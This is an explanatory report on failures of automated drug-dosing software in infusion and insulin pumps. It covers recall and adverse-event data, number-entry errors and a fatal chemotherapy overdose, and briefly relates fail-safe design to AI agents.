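# Failures of automated drug-dosing software and what they teach about fail-safe AI agents

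## What is drug-dosing software, and what does it mean to fail safely?

Drug-dosing software controls how much of a drug enters a patient's body, and when. Most of it runs inside infusion pumps, devices that push fluid or drugs into the body at a programmed rate. Hospitals use them to give antibiotics, chemotherapy, painkillers, liquid nutrition and, in intensive care, drugs that maintain blood pressure. People with diabetes can wear a small pump that delivers insulin continuously. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these pumps. Its *White Paper* (2010) on pump safety credited them with finer control than giving fluids by hand and with fewer medication errors, but it also listed software defects among the most common problems that users and manufacturers reported.

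Before the 1970s, nurses hung a bag above the bed and adjusted the drip by hand. The conventional pumps that followed accepted only a rate in milliliters per hour, according to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*. Around the end of the twentieth century, manufacturers added software, mostly a lookup table, that compares the programmed dose with limits the hospital has set. Pumps with this software are called "smart pumps".

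### The main devices

A large-volume pump draws fluid from a bag or bottle. In many, rollers pinch a flexible tube to push the fluid along, a method called peristalsis. The usual range is 0.1 to 999 milliliters per hour (mL/h), according to *Large-Volume Infusion Pumps* (2015) from ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical equipment, so one keypad has to handle rates that differ almost ten-thousandfold. In a syringe pump, as the trade magazine TechNation describes it, a motor presses the plunger of an ordinary syringe, which suits small volumes and slow rates.

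A patient-controlled analgesia pump lets patients give themselves painkillers, usually opioids, by pressing a button. The button delivers a bolus, which is a single dose given quickly rather than as a continuous infusion. The software limits how much the patient can get this way, typically by not responding to the button for some minutes after each dose.

Insulin pumps are smaller and mostly used outside hospitals. In a typical one, the Tandem Mobi, a motor pushes insulin from a disposable cartridge through a thin tube into the tissue under the skin, according to the recall record that RegDataLab (2025) reproduces. The pump delivers a steady background flow, called basal insulin, and extra doses called boluses. Some insulin pumps are also part of a closed-loop system, which measures the patient and adjusts the dose without a person deciding each change. According to the FDA, Tandem's Control-IQ+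 software uses readings from a glucose sensor to predict glucose levels, and raises, lowers or suspends the basal flow accordingly. It can also add correction boluses. Most hospital pumps, by contrast, deliver the dose that someone programmed.

### One infusion, step by step

A doctor treating a 70-kilogram man in intensive care whose blood pressure has collapsed might order norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Hospitals use software to process such an order even before a pump is involved. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* divides the path of a drug into prescribing, transcribing, dispensing and administering. Hospitals have put computers at each stage, including order-entry systems for doctors, dispensing robots in the pharmacy, and bar codes that nurses scan at the bedside.

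The pharmacy sends up a bag with 4 milligrams of the drug in 250 mL of fluid, or 16 micrograms per mL. The nurse picks norepinephrine from a list on the pump's screen and enters the weight and the dose. The pump's motor needs a flow rate, so the software converts:

rate = dose × weight × 60 ÷ concentration = 0.1 × 70 × 60 ÷ 16 ≈ 26 mL/h

An error in any of these numbers directly changes the rate. If the nurse enters the weight as 154 pounds instead of 70 kilograms, the calculated rate is 58 mL/h. The FDA lists this mix-up in its *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* and faults the screen for leaving the unit unclear.

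Before the motor starts, the software checks the entry against the drug library, the hospital's list of drugs stored in the pump, with allowed concentrations and dose limits. Nurses can override a soft limit after a warning, but if an entry breaks a hard limit, the pump will not start until the number changes. If the hospital sets the soft limit for norepinephrine at 0.5 and the hard limit at 3, a slipped decimal point that turns 0.1 into 1 triggers a warning, and one that turns it into 10 blocks the infusion. A weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms would get past both limits, because the dose per kilogram still reads 0.1. Nurses can also skip the library by running a "basic infusion", a mode without dose checks that appears in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*. The evidence on how much harm the limits prevent in practice is mixed.

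Once the nurse presses start, the software converts 26 mL/h into motor movement that delivers about 7 microliters every second. Pumps generally have no meter for the drug entering the vein. The software calculates the volume from how far the motor has turned, so the accuracy of that figure depends on the tubing between the motor and the vein. *FDA Early Alert Issued After Cardinal Health Updates Instructions for Presource Packs* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a warning about this that the FDA passed on in October 2026. The manufacturer BD had found that some tubing sets for its Alaris pumps, including those with filters, check valves or very narrow tubing, performed worse than it had told customers, mostly at rates under 1 mL/h and in boluses of 5 mL or less. BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths by August, but the FDA noted that users may not readily detect the deviation.

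Sensors detect the cruder problems. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps* lists a detector for air in the line, pressure sensors that pick up a blocked line or vein, and a backup battery that keeps the infusion going through a power cut. A blockage (an "occlusion") takes time to register because the pressure builds only as the motor keeps pushing. If the tubing can stretch to hold an extra half milliliter before the pressure reaches the alarm threshold, a blockage in the norepinephrine infusion will set off the alarm in a little over a minute, while one in an infusion running at 0.5 mL/h will take an hour. When the alarm sounds, the software usually stops the motor as well, and nothing more flows until a person comes.

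When the programmed volume runs out, many pumps drop to a low "keep vein open" rate instead of stopping, since blood sitting still in the catheter can clot and block it. On the Alaris pump, the hospital picks a rate between 1 and 20 mL/h, according to a nursing-school training page, LSUHSC's *Alaris® Pump module*. The best rate seems unsettled. *Determining an Appropriate To-Keep-Vein-Open (TKVO) Infusion Rate* (2021) uses computer simulations to suggest that 10 mL/h may be too little to clear the catheter tip and that 30 to 40 mL/h works best. A University of Toledo nursing guideline (2024) has nurses flush the line instead of running a continuous trickle, citing research that finds no significant difference in how long lines last. The low rate protects the line but does not maintain the treatment. At 1 mL/h, the man in the example would get about 4 percent of his norepinephrine, and his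 blood pressure would fall.

### Ways of failing

Anything that goes wrong along this chain reaches the patient as over-delivery (more drug than intended) or under-delivery (less than intended, or none at all). The FDA calls these over-infusion and under-infusion in its *Infusion Pump* glossary. Engineers have terms for how a system should behave after a fault, and most of them come from work on trains, aircraft and cars.

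A safe state is a condition in which a faulty system does acceptably little harm until someone repairs or replaces it. A clothes iron with its heating element off is in a safe state. A system is fail-safe if its design makes a fault lead to a safe state. On an old railway semaphore signal, for example, a cable holds the arm up at "clear"; if the cable snaps, gravity drops the arm to "danger" and the trains stop.

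A fail-stop system, which is easy to confuse with a fail-safe one, halts when it detects a fault, whether or not halting is safe. If a powered wheelchair cuts its motor at the first sign of trouble, this is a nuisance in a living room but could kill the user on a railway crossing. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function despite the fault, as a mains-powered smoke alarm does when the power fails and its battery takes over. A degraded mode is one that a system enters after a fault, with fewer functions or tighter limits. For example, a car with an engine fault may enter limp-home mode, in which it still runs, but slowly.

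Insulin pumps have a degraded mode of this sort. According to the FDA record of one recall, users were told to switch off Control-IQ+ and keep using the pump, which then delivers insulin on a preset profile and no longer adjusts to glucose. If the pump itself stops working, users need a fallback, which is the mode, device or person that takes over when normal operation ends. For a different Tandem fault, in which software wrongly detected a motor failure, users were told in the FDA notice to switch to the backup method of insulin delivery they had agreed with their doctor.

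These terms have less consistent meanings than the definitions above suggest. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that the car industry's literature uses the same terms in different ways, sometimes without defining them. They reserve "fail-operational" for a system that keeps its full performance, and call anything less "fail-degraded". The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom they cite, requires only a minimal level of service for a system to be fail-operational. Kopetz's looser definition is more useful for pumps, because a vital drug flowing at a fixed rate may be all the patient needs for the next ten minutes.

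Stolte and colleagues make two other points that matter more than the labels. First, a system is fail-safe only with respect to particular faults or combinations of faults. A pump may handle a dead battery well but a corrupted drug library badly. A manufacturer who wants to show that a pump is safe therefore has to write something like an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Second, nobody can judge whether a state is safe by looking at the failed part alone. In their example of electronic steering with two motors, if one motor fails and goes limp, the car is safe only if the other can still turn the wheels.

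A pump is part of a system that includes a sick person, so no single condition of the pump is safe for everyone. Too much of an opioid slows breathing and can stop it, so when a pump delivering morphine goes wrong, halting the motor is usually safer, because the pain returns but the patient keeps breathing. Halting the norepinephrine in the example above can make blood pressure collapse within minutes and may kill the patient. Insulin falls in between, since a short gap does little harm and a long one does a great deal. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps whose software raised occlusion alarms when nothing was blocked and then suspended insulin until the user responded. The pumps were designed to stop when they detected a blockage, but here stopping caused harm. By the time of the announcement, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated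 with the problem, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026).

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, rather than only answering questions. Halting is not always a safe state for an agent, because stopping partway through a job can do more damage than carrying on, for example when only half of a company's records have been moved to a new database.

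### Recalls and adverse event reports

Much of what people outside the manufacturers can learn about pump failures comes from recalls and reports of harm, and both are easy to misread. A recall doesn't always take a device out of use. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* explains that the word covers both removals, which do take the product out of use, and corrections, which fix the problem where the product is. A correction can be a repair, a new label, a changed setting or a software update. The Tandem Mobi recall included both, since the company asked for some pumps back and sent new instructions to the owners of the rest. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves. The FDA can order one but has rarely needed to.

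The FDA then classifies each recall by how dangerous the fault is. Class I, the most serious, means there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. Class II means the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a slight chance of causing serious harm. Class III means the product is unlikely to hurt anyone. A recall can be Class I even if nobody has died, as the Mobi's was, because the class depends on the risk of harm.

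The FDA glossary defines an adverse event as anything unwanted that happens to a patient in connection with a medical product. openFDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* explains that manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events involving devices, while doctors, nurses and patients may choose to. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. For decades these reports have gone into a public database called MAUDE, which the FDA scheduled for replacement by a new system, AEMS, in May 2026.

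The reports are useful for learning how a device can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers against using them to calculate rates, follow trends over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, and a report does not establish that the device caused the harm. The reports also don't record how many people used the device without trouble, so a pump may have twice as many reports as its rival only because twice as many hospitals bought it.

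## How often do pumps fail, and how much of it is software?

In April 2010 the FDA said it had received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009. Companies conducted 87 pump recalls in the same period, 14 of them Class I and 70 Class II. No single manufacturer, type of pump or place of use accounted for the reports and recalls.

The number of deaths among those reports is less clear. The FDA press release gave a figure of more than 500. *FDA stepping up oversight of drug pumps* (Stobbe, 2010) reports that on the same day Jeffrey Shuren, who headed the agency's device center, told journalists the figure was 710. 24x7's *Infusion Device Concerns Spark Action from AAMI* gives 712 deaths but only 52,000 incidents. None of these sources explains how the figures were counted, so any explanation for the differences is a guess. 710 is also "more than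 500", and the press office may have used an older or more cautious count. Totals would also differ if staff included different types of pump, searched the database on different days, or counted a death twice when both the hospital and the manufacturer reported it.

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a nonprofit that held a summit on pumps with the FDA that October, repeated the higher figure in *Infusing Patients Safely* (2010) and added that no other medical technology had as many reported events and deaths. Deaths made up roughly 1 percent of the reports on either count. The rest were injuries and malfunctions, but none of these documents gives the proportion of each.

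Simmons (2010), in *FDA Calls for Reducing Infusion Pump Risks*, reported that Shuren thought even 700 might be a "gross underestimate", because most deaths from pumps may never reach the FDA as device malfunctions. When a very sick patient dies, the staff may have no reason to suspect the pump. But a report of a death doesn't show that the pump caused it, so the true number could be higher or lower than 710.

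Doctors and nurses used to get the blame for many of these events because people assumed they had mistyped something. By 2010, Stobbe wrote, FDA officials had come to believe that software and design were at the root of many of them. The agency's White Paper, however, gave no numbers for any of the causes.

### Seventy Class I recalls

In *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019) classified 70 Class I recalls from the FDA's website, covering 2001 to 2017, by kind of hazard and direct cause. The cause could be the device itself or its interaction with the operator, the patient or the surroundings. They also counted the faults behind each recall, and one recall could have several.

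The device accounted for 64 of the 72 direct causes identified, and problems between operator and device for only 6. The most common faults were failures of components such as sensors, doors and keypads (22), followed by software failures (17), alarm failures (15) and power failures (9). In 10 of the 15 alarm failures, the pump gave no alarm when it should have. In the other 5, it gave a false alarm, which could stop the infusion.

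Software played a part in 17 of 70 recalls, or 24 percent. This slightly understates the share for software-driven pumps, because 12 of the recalls were of passive products, such as disposable equipment, that run no software. Among the 58 recalls of powered devices, the share was 29 percent.

Whether the patient gets too much or too little of the drug matters more for fail-safe design. Of the 66 recalls with a stated harm, 36 involved an underdose, 18 an overdose, 9 incorrect treatment and 3 infection. When a pump halts, the patient gets too little of the drug, and Gao and colleagues traced much of the interrupted treatment to unexpected shutdowns, power failures and broken components. They considered interruption the hazard that causes the most serious injuries.

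The two-to-one ratio is less reliable than it looks. It compares numbers of recalls, not patients, so a fault that killed several people counts the same as one that hurt nobody. It also depends on choosing one main harm per recall. When Gao and colleagues classified 47 of the recalls in a way that let each count in both directions, 32 involved too little of something reaching the patient and 27 involved too much.

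Newer incident reports also suggest that under-delivery is more common than over-delivery. In the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database, which gathers reports and recalls for each type of device, general-purpose pumps have 5,925 reports since 2021 of a failure to infuse and 5,668 of under-infusion, compared with 6,585 of over-infusion. For patient-controlled analgesia pumps, the FDA lists 1,396 failures to infuse and 286 under-infusions, compared with 431 over-infusions. One report can fall into several of these categories, so the under-delivery figures may overlap. For insulin pumps that work with a glucose sensor, the FDA has 9,847 reports of high blood sugar, the usual result of too little insulin, and 2,056 of low blood sugar. People with diabetes get high blood sugar for many reasons unrelated to the pump, so I would not rely on the exact ratio.

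### Who decides what counts as software

The FDA also assigns a cause to each recall. Gao and colleagues count 17 software recalls among these 70, but they list only 7 under the FDA's software categories (six under "software design" and one under software manufacturing or deployment). The largest FDA category is "device design", with 28 recalls.

The two counts measure different things. The FDA picks a single root cause from a list of 44, according to *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, and most of the codes that Gao and colleagues list describe a problem with a company's design, materials or manufacturing process. Gao and colleagues counted what failed in the pump. If a sensor's signal drifts, the software misreads it, and the pump shuts down without an alarm, their method could record a component failure, a software failure and an alarm failure.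 An FDA analyst would have to choose one code, and "device design" would fit.

The FDA's count therefore probably understates how often software is involved, since a bad design can include bad code. Gao and colleagues' count may be too high, because hardware can also cause the unexpected shutdowns and communication errors that they treat as typical signs of software failure. Their own introduction describes a hospital where pumps stopped for no apparent reason, and the cause turned out to be corroded or damaged connectors between the units. They also don't report checking whether a second reader would classify the recalls the same way.

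Studies of medical devices in general report figures in between. In *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012) examined 1,845 recalls from January 2009 to May 2011 and attributed 15 percent to software. *Evidence-based clinical engineering* cites a study by Alemzadeh and colleagues in which 1,210 of 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 involved computers. Software bugs accounted for 64 percent of those, or about 15 percent of all recalls.

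A cruder method is to search the recall notices for the word "software". Chen (2026) found it in 145 of 1,180 pump recall records, or 12 percent, in a trade-site article titled *FDA Infusion Pump Recalls*. That share is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that software and alarm defects "dominate". Such a search produces few false hits. Kramer and colleagues checked 537 device recalls that mentioned software and found that it was the actual reason for 523. But the search misses any software fault that the company described only by its symptom, such as a frozen screen.

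Few incident reports attribute pump problems to software. The FDA has about 1.4 million reports on general-purpose pumps since 2021, and only 6,422 of them, less than half a percent, carry the code "Computer Software Problem". More than half carry the code "Crack". Part of the reason is that people report what they can see, and a nurse can see a crack or a false alarm but not the software behind it. Each cracked pump also gets its own report, whereas a programming mistake is present in every pump that runs the same version and may lead to a single recall. Recalls are therefore a better guide, and software accounts for an estimated tenth to a quarter of the most serious ones.

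### The count up to 2026

In Gao and colleagues' data, Class I recalls rose until 2006, fell for five years, and peaked in 2013, the year of a fifth of all the recalls. Pumps have remained prominent since then, accounting for 10 of 32 FDA device recalls in 2020, according to *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology*. That total is so small that it must cover only Class I, the most serious class.

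The FDA database lists 90 recalls for general-purpose pumps alone between February 2021 and March 2026. Of these, 46 are Class I, 43 are Class II and one is Class III.

| Year | Recalls posted | Of these, Class I | Adverse event reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | 10 | 199,342 |
| 2022 | 5 | 2 | 888,020 |
| 2023 | 15 | 8 | 165,838 |
| 2024 | 28 | 12 | 57,730 |
| 2025 | 23 | 14 | 53,488 |
| 2026 (part of year) | 7 | 0 | 17,549 |

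That is about nine Class I recalls a year, against about four a year in Gao and colleagues' study, which covered more types of pump. The lists may not count the same thing, so the apparent steep rise may not be real. Six of the ten Class I recalls in 2021 came from small firms whose names, such as Infusion Pump Repair and The Biomed Guys, suggest they are servicing companies, and several such firms can recall the same part. Some recalls by the manufacturer Smiths Medical appear on the same dates under both general-purpose and patient-controlled analgesia pumps, so adding up the FDA's lists would count them twice.

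*Device Failures and Compliance Gaps in Infusion Pumps* (Staffin, Kumar and Kamaraj, 2025), which used a different FDA database and covered more types of pump, found that recalls nearly doubled, from 28 in 2022 to 55 in 2024. In the table, recalls grew more than fivefold over the same period, from 5 to 28.

Incident reports moved the other way, falling by 94 percent between 2022 and 2025. Pumps can't have become that much safer in three years. The database doesn't record why reports peaked in 2022, but so many are labelled "Crack" that a company probably filed a huge batch on damaged casings. Reports from MedSun, an FDA network of hospitals and other clinical sites, changed much less. Staffin and colleagues counted 236 in 2022, 190 in 2023 and 203 in 2024. The choice of data series can therefore make pumps appear to be getting safer or more dangerous.

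A large recall of a computerized pump also does not have to involve its code. The 2026 recall of BD Alaris tubing sets is of the most serious type, but it concerns tubing and accuracy. Newsroom America's *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026) mentions software versions only to identify the affected pumps.

### Why there is no failure rate

The FDA data don't include the number of infusions, so they can't show how often pumps fail per infusion. The closest substitute is the number of pumps. A footnote in the FDA White Paper cites a market estimate of over two million in US hospitals and other healthcare settings in 2006. Dividing the 56,000 reports by five years and two million pumps gives about one report a year for every 180 pumps. But the reports also cover pumps used at home, and a hospital pump may run hundreds of infusions a year or none.

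The number of failures is also uncertain. Hospitals don't have to report near misses, and how many they report depends heavily on how managers treat staff who speak up. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former US soldiers, set up a patient safety center in 1999 and stopped punishing staff for reporting. Reports of close calls then increased 900-fold, according to AAMI. An increase that large must come mostly from staff reporting more of the close calls that were already happening.

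Kramer and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's public database come from manufacturers, who depend on what customers tell them. Reports can also take months to appear. One of the team submitted a report about a security flaw in a defibrillator as a test, and it took nine months to show up in the database. Pat Baird, an engineer at the pump manufacturer Baxter, read more than 1,000 reports for the 2010 summit and found that they often didn't answer basic questions about what had happened. Death reports were much less informative than injury reports. The FDA cautioned that even Baird's conclusions might not be sound, given the quality of the data.

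Recalls, like reports, partly follow market share, as Gao and colleagues caution about the four companies that accounted for 57 percent of the recalls in their study. Reports about a type of device also partly reflect how much people use it. *Insulin pumps have most reported problems in FDA database* (Mohr and Weiss, 2018) found that insulin pumps and their parts had more reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths than any other device, which is partly to be expected because people wear them day and night. Recalls also depend on how closely regulators watch a device. Class I recalls peaked a few years after the FDA announced closer scrutiny of pumps in 2010, so the peak may reflect that scrutiny as much as worse pumps.

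Investigating individual incidents produces better evidence about causes, but much less of it. According to AAMI, the Veterans Health Administration completed 129 such investigations of infusion pumps in 11 years, interviewing staff and examining the devices and records. Of these, 69 involved patient-controlled analgesia pumps. The investigators concluded that more than 60 percent of the adverse events with these pumps could have been prevented by a built-in monitor of exhaled carbon dioxide, which can reveal that an opioid is slowing the patient's breathing.

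## How does a wrong dose get into a pump?

A pump set to the wrong dose usually delivers it accurately and without an alarm. The error can happen while the number is being entered or earlier, when someone works out what to enter, and a safeguard against one kind of error often does nothing about the other. Recall figures are little help in estimating how common either kind is, because companies recall pumps for product defects, and the figures rarely include a nurse's typing or arithmetic mistakes.

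### One press, two digits

In August 2006 Cardinal Health recalled its Alaris SE infusion pumps because the keypad sometimes registered a digit twice when the nurse pressed it once. The FDA's *Class 1 Recall* (2006) calls this defect "key bounce". The Department of Veterans Affairs, or VA (2006), sent its hospitals an alert with an example from the FDA. A nurse who wants 4.8 mL/h presses 4, the keypad registers 44, and after the nurse enters the decimal point and the 8, the pump is set to 44.8 mL/h. In another example from the FDA, 10 mL/h becomes 100.

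The harm depends on which key bounces and enters its digit twice. If the 8 in 4.8 repeats instead of the 4, the result is 4.88, which is less than 2 percent too high. If either digit of 10 repeats, the patient gets ten or eleven times the intended rate.

When a key is pressed, its electrical contacts often make and break several times within milliseconds, so designers normally have the software ignore repeats within a set time. If that time is too short, the pump counts bounces as extra presses, and if it is too long, the pump drops the second zero when someone means to enter 100. Cardinal Health blamed an oversensitive keypad and was testing a less sensitive one, whereas the FDA lists key bounce under software problems.

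US marshals seized about 1,300 of the pumps at the factory, but hospitals went on using theirs. The company's instructions to those hospitals all relied on a person noticing an error. Nurses were to stand squarely in front of the keypad, count the beeps, compare the screen with the order, and ask a colleague to check high-risk drugs. Before leaving the room, they were to look at the drip chamber and judge whether the fluid was running too fast.

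Cardinal Health said it knew of no patient whom key bounce had directly harmed. This is weak evidence that none was harmed, because afterwards a bounce looks just like a typing error. *Reducing number entry errors* (Thimbleby and Cairns, 2010) describes a report to the FDA in which an Alaris pump ran at 68 mL/h instead of 6.8 and the patient died the next day. Investigators found that the decimal point key needed more force than the digit keys, so a nurse could easily believe the point had registered when it hadn't. Many medical devices log only the number the software accepted, not the keys pressed, so nobody can tell from the log whether the nurse skipped the point or the pump missed it.

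### The same errors on a phone

Tenfold errors later turned up in the app for the Omnipod 5, an insulin pump that people can control from their own phone. The app's calculator suggests a bolus, and the user can change the amount. The Android version ignored a decimal point if it was the first character typed, according to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*. Someone who typed ".2" to get 0.2 units was offered 2 units, and ".20" could become 20, a hundred times the intended dose. The Class I recall, in late 2023, covered 28,919 devices in the United States. The FDA listed two injuries and no deaths.

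The Omnipod app ignored a decimal point when there was no zero in front of it, and the danger of writing doses this way was already well known. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, tells clinicians never to write ".5 mg", because a reader who overlooks the point will see 5 mg. The FDA adopted these guidelines in 2006, according to Thimbleby and Cairns.

Insulet, the manufacturer, released a corrected version in December 2023. About a year and a half later, a different bug made its iPhone app lose the decimal point. Many countries write 0,1 where Americans write 0.1, and the app did not recognize the comma. American users whose phones were set to the comma format could not enter a decimal separator, so 0.1 units could become 1, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025). People had downloaded the app 122,823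 times, and about 80,000 were actively using it.

In September 2025 Insulet recalled the iPhone app again. A second FDA record with the same title (2025) reports that a digit appeared twice if users tapped it while holding a finger on the entry field to magnify the field. This is in effect the same problem as key bounce nineteen years earlier, though a phone has no mechanical keypad. The recall affected 174,013 units.

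The duplicated digit could also end up in a stored setting, such as the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The calculator divides by this number, so the error would lead to too little insulin, although the FDA warns only of too much. If 10 became 100, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate would get 0.6 units instead of 6, and so would every similar meal until someone noticed.

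The FDA put both iPhone recalls in Class II. It gives no reason, but few Americans use a decimal comma or magnify a field while typing in it, whereas people often leave out the zero in 0.2.

### Rejecting malformed numbers

Thimbleby and Cairns argue that errors like these recur because programmers write new number-entry code for each device and give little thought to what happens when someone mistypes. They tested various devices by keying in 1.2.3, which is not a number. A Graseby 3400 infusion pump accepted it as 1.3, a Graseby 500 as 1.2 and a Casio calculator as 1.23, all without reporting an error.

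Some pumps also mishandled valid numbers. The Baxter Colleague ignored the decimal point in numbers above 100, so 100.5 became 1005. The Graseby 3400 restarted the entry without warning if the user paused for about four seconds, which could turn 1.9 into 9.

Thimbleby and Cairns propose that the device check the entry after every keystroke. If no valid number could begin with what the user has typed, the device beeps and turns the screen red until the user corrects it. If the entry is incomplete, such as "0.", the device waits for more and will not accept it. A valid number must follow the ISMP's rules, which forbid a decimal point with no digit before it and a trailing zero, as in 1.0. It must also follow two rules they added, which forbid a second decimal point and unnecessary leading zeros.

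The researchers estimated the benefit by simulating typing, because keying errors are so rare that an experiment with people would have needed too many participants. They counted "out by 10" errors, in which the device acts on a number at least ten times too large or too small. One program took every number from 0.01 to 99.99, worked through the ways of miskeying it, and added up the probabilities. They checked its results against a random simulation and an algebraic version.

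The result depends on what kind of slip people make. If someone entering 0.5 hits "enter" instead of the 5, the device can reject the resulting "0.", but hitting a wrong digit usually leaves a valid number. Thimbleby and Cairns call the ratio of early endings to other slips *k*. With a 1 percent chance of error per keystroke, rejecting invalid entries blocked 33 percent of out-by-10 errors at *k* = 0.5 and 53 percent at *k* = 10. Their headline claim that blocking roughly halves these errors therefore holds only if early endings are several times as common as other slips. This is plausible, since many keys on a pump end the entry, but there are no logs to check it against.

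The check would have caught only some of the recalled faults. In the table, the rows for 1.5 and 2 units are illustrations, and the others use the FDA's figures.

| Fault | Intended | Accepted | Would the check block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaris SE, 2006: digit registers twice | 4.8 | 44.8 | No |
| Omnipod 5, 2023: leading point ignored | .2 | 2 | Yes, if it runs before the point is lost |
| Omnipod 5, May 2025: no decimal separator | 0.1 | 1 | Yes, because "01" has a needless leading zero |
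| The same fault with a larger dose | 1.5 | 15 | No |
| Omnipod 5, September 2025: digit duplicated | 2 | 22 | No |

Blocking can also backfire. Thimbleby and Cairns concede that a user might clear the warning by typing another digit instead of correcting the mistake, and that an embarrassing beep could make a nervous user more error-prone. Still, the check takes almost no effort to add and doesn't affect anyone who types correctly.

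### Keypads and up-down keys

Some pumps have arrow keys instead of digit keys, and the user holds one down until the right number appears, as on an alarm clock. *Number Entry Interfaces and Their Effects on Error Detection* (Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox, 2011) compared arrow keys with digit keys. Each of 22 volunteers entered the same 100 numbers on both, all decimals between 0 and 10. The software simulated a key bounce on four of the last 17 entries, and a camera tracked where people looked.

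The 18 participants in the analysis left an average of 3.6 errors uncorrected with the keypad and 1.6 with the arrows. They missed an average of 1.7 of the four planted bounces with the keypad and 0.3 with the arrows. They left out the decimal point 28 times with the keypad and never with the arrows. The keypad errors were also far larger, off by an average of 71, compared with 0.9 for the arrows.

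The eye tracking suggests why. Over the 100 numbers, people using the keypad looked at its keys for 271 seconds and at the display for only 26. With the arrows, they looked at the display for 553 seconds, because they couldn't otherwise tell when to stop. But entering a number with the arrows took 8.2 seconds, five times as long as with the keypad, and led to other errors. One participant made 17 errors like entering 7.04 instead of 7.4, possibly because the display always showed two decimal places.

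The participants were computer users clicking on a screen with a mouse, and later experiments with physical keys did not find the same advantage. Wiseman's *Designing for Numerical Transcription Typing* reports low error rates for both designs on a prototype pump. In *The Effect Of Interface Type On Visual Error Checking Behavior*, by Wiseman, Borghouts and colleagues, the rates were almost identical, at 1.36 percent for the keypad and 1.41 percent for the arrows. Arrow keys probably don't make people more accurate, but they do rule out the lost decimal point. That alone may justify them where a tenfold error could kill and the nurse has a few seconds to spare.

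### Four days of chemotherapy in four hours

Better keys would not have helped a 43-year-old woman who received treatment for advanced cancer in 2006 at the Cross Cancer Institute in Edmonton, which Medical News Today identifies. Her nurse entered exactly the number she or he meant to enter. ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) reconstructs what happened. On July 31 the patient was due to go home with a portable pump that would give her 5,250 mg of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, over four days. The doctor's order gave the total dose and the duration but no flow rate, so the nurse had to work it out:

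5,250 mg ÷ 4 days = 1,312.5 mg per day

1,312.5 mg per day ÷ 45.57 mg/mL = 28.8 mL per day

28.8 mL per day ÷ 24 hours = 1.2 mL/h

The nurse left out the last step and programmed 28.8 mL/h. At 24 times the intended rate, 96 hours of treatment ran in four.

Several checks could have caught this. The nurse compared the result with the pharmacy's label, which prominently listed 28.8 mL as the volume per 24 hours and gave the correct hourly rate after it in parentheses. A second nurse, who was on the way to another task and found no calculator, checked the calculation mentally and on scrap paper and agreed with it. The pump, an Abbott AIM Plus, had no dose limits and did not show how long the infusion would last. A rough estimate would have exposed the mistake, since 130 mL at 30 mL/h lasts about four hours, and the infusion was meant to last four days. But the first nurse had never given a four-day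 fluorouracil infusion, and 28.8 mL/h was an ordinary rate for other drugs in the clinic.

The patient heard the pump beep that evening and found the bag empty. There was no antidote. She felt well for two days, then became steadily sicker, and died on August 22.

ISMP Canada had nurses at another clinic program the same model of pump from the same kind of label. In three of the five sessions, someone entered a wrong value. One nurse entered 28.8 mL/h and confirmed it to an assistant playing the second checker. When asked whether that rate made sense for a four-day infusion, she said yes. Five sessions are too few to estimate an error rate, and none of the nurses had used this pump before, but the test shows that the mistake did not depend on one careless person.

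This kind of error wasn't new. ISMP Canada found seven similar cases, all fatal, and one patient who survived a similar overdose after receiving only a third of the other chemotherapy drug. In one of the fatal cases, staff had entered 83.3 mL/h instead of 83.3 mg/h. A similar error happened again in 2015, when a new, wrongly programmed pump gave a young patient 4,500 mg of fluorouracil within 2 hours instead of 46 hours, according to Managed Healthcare Executive.

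### Why people miss errors on the confirmation screen

Most pumps show the programmed dose and ask the user to confirm it before the infusion starts. Manufacturers rely heavily on this step. When Insulet warned Android users about the missing decimal point, it told them to check the dose before tapping "confirm", before pressing "start", and again during delivery, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 App* (2024). It added, correctly, that the app always delivers the amount the user confirms. A user who had asked for 0.2 units and saw 2 could have cancelled, but users can also confirm a dose without reading it.

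People often confirm a number without a final check. Wiseman and colleagues tracked the eyes of 22 volunteers copying numbers and found that in 75 percent of entries they pressed "confirm" without a last look at what they had typed. The share rose from 68 to about 78 percent when they also had to keep a game of Tetris going, which simulated the interruptions of real work. The volunteers may have glanced at the number while typing, which the analysis did not count, but they would have missed a key bounce that repeated the last digit.

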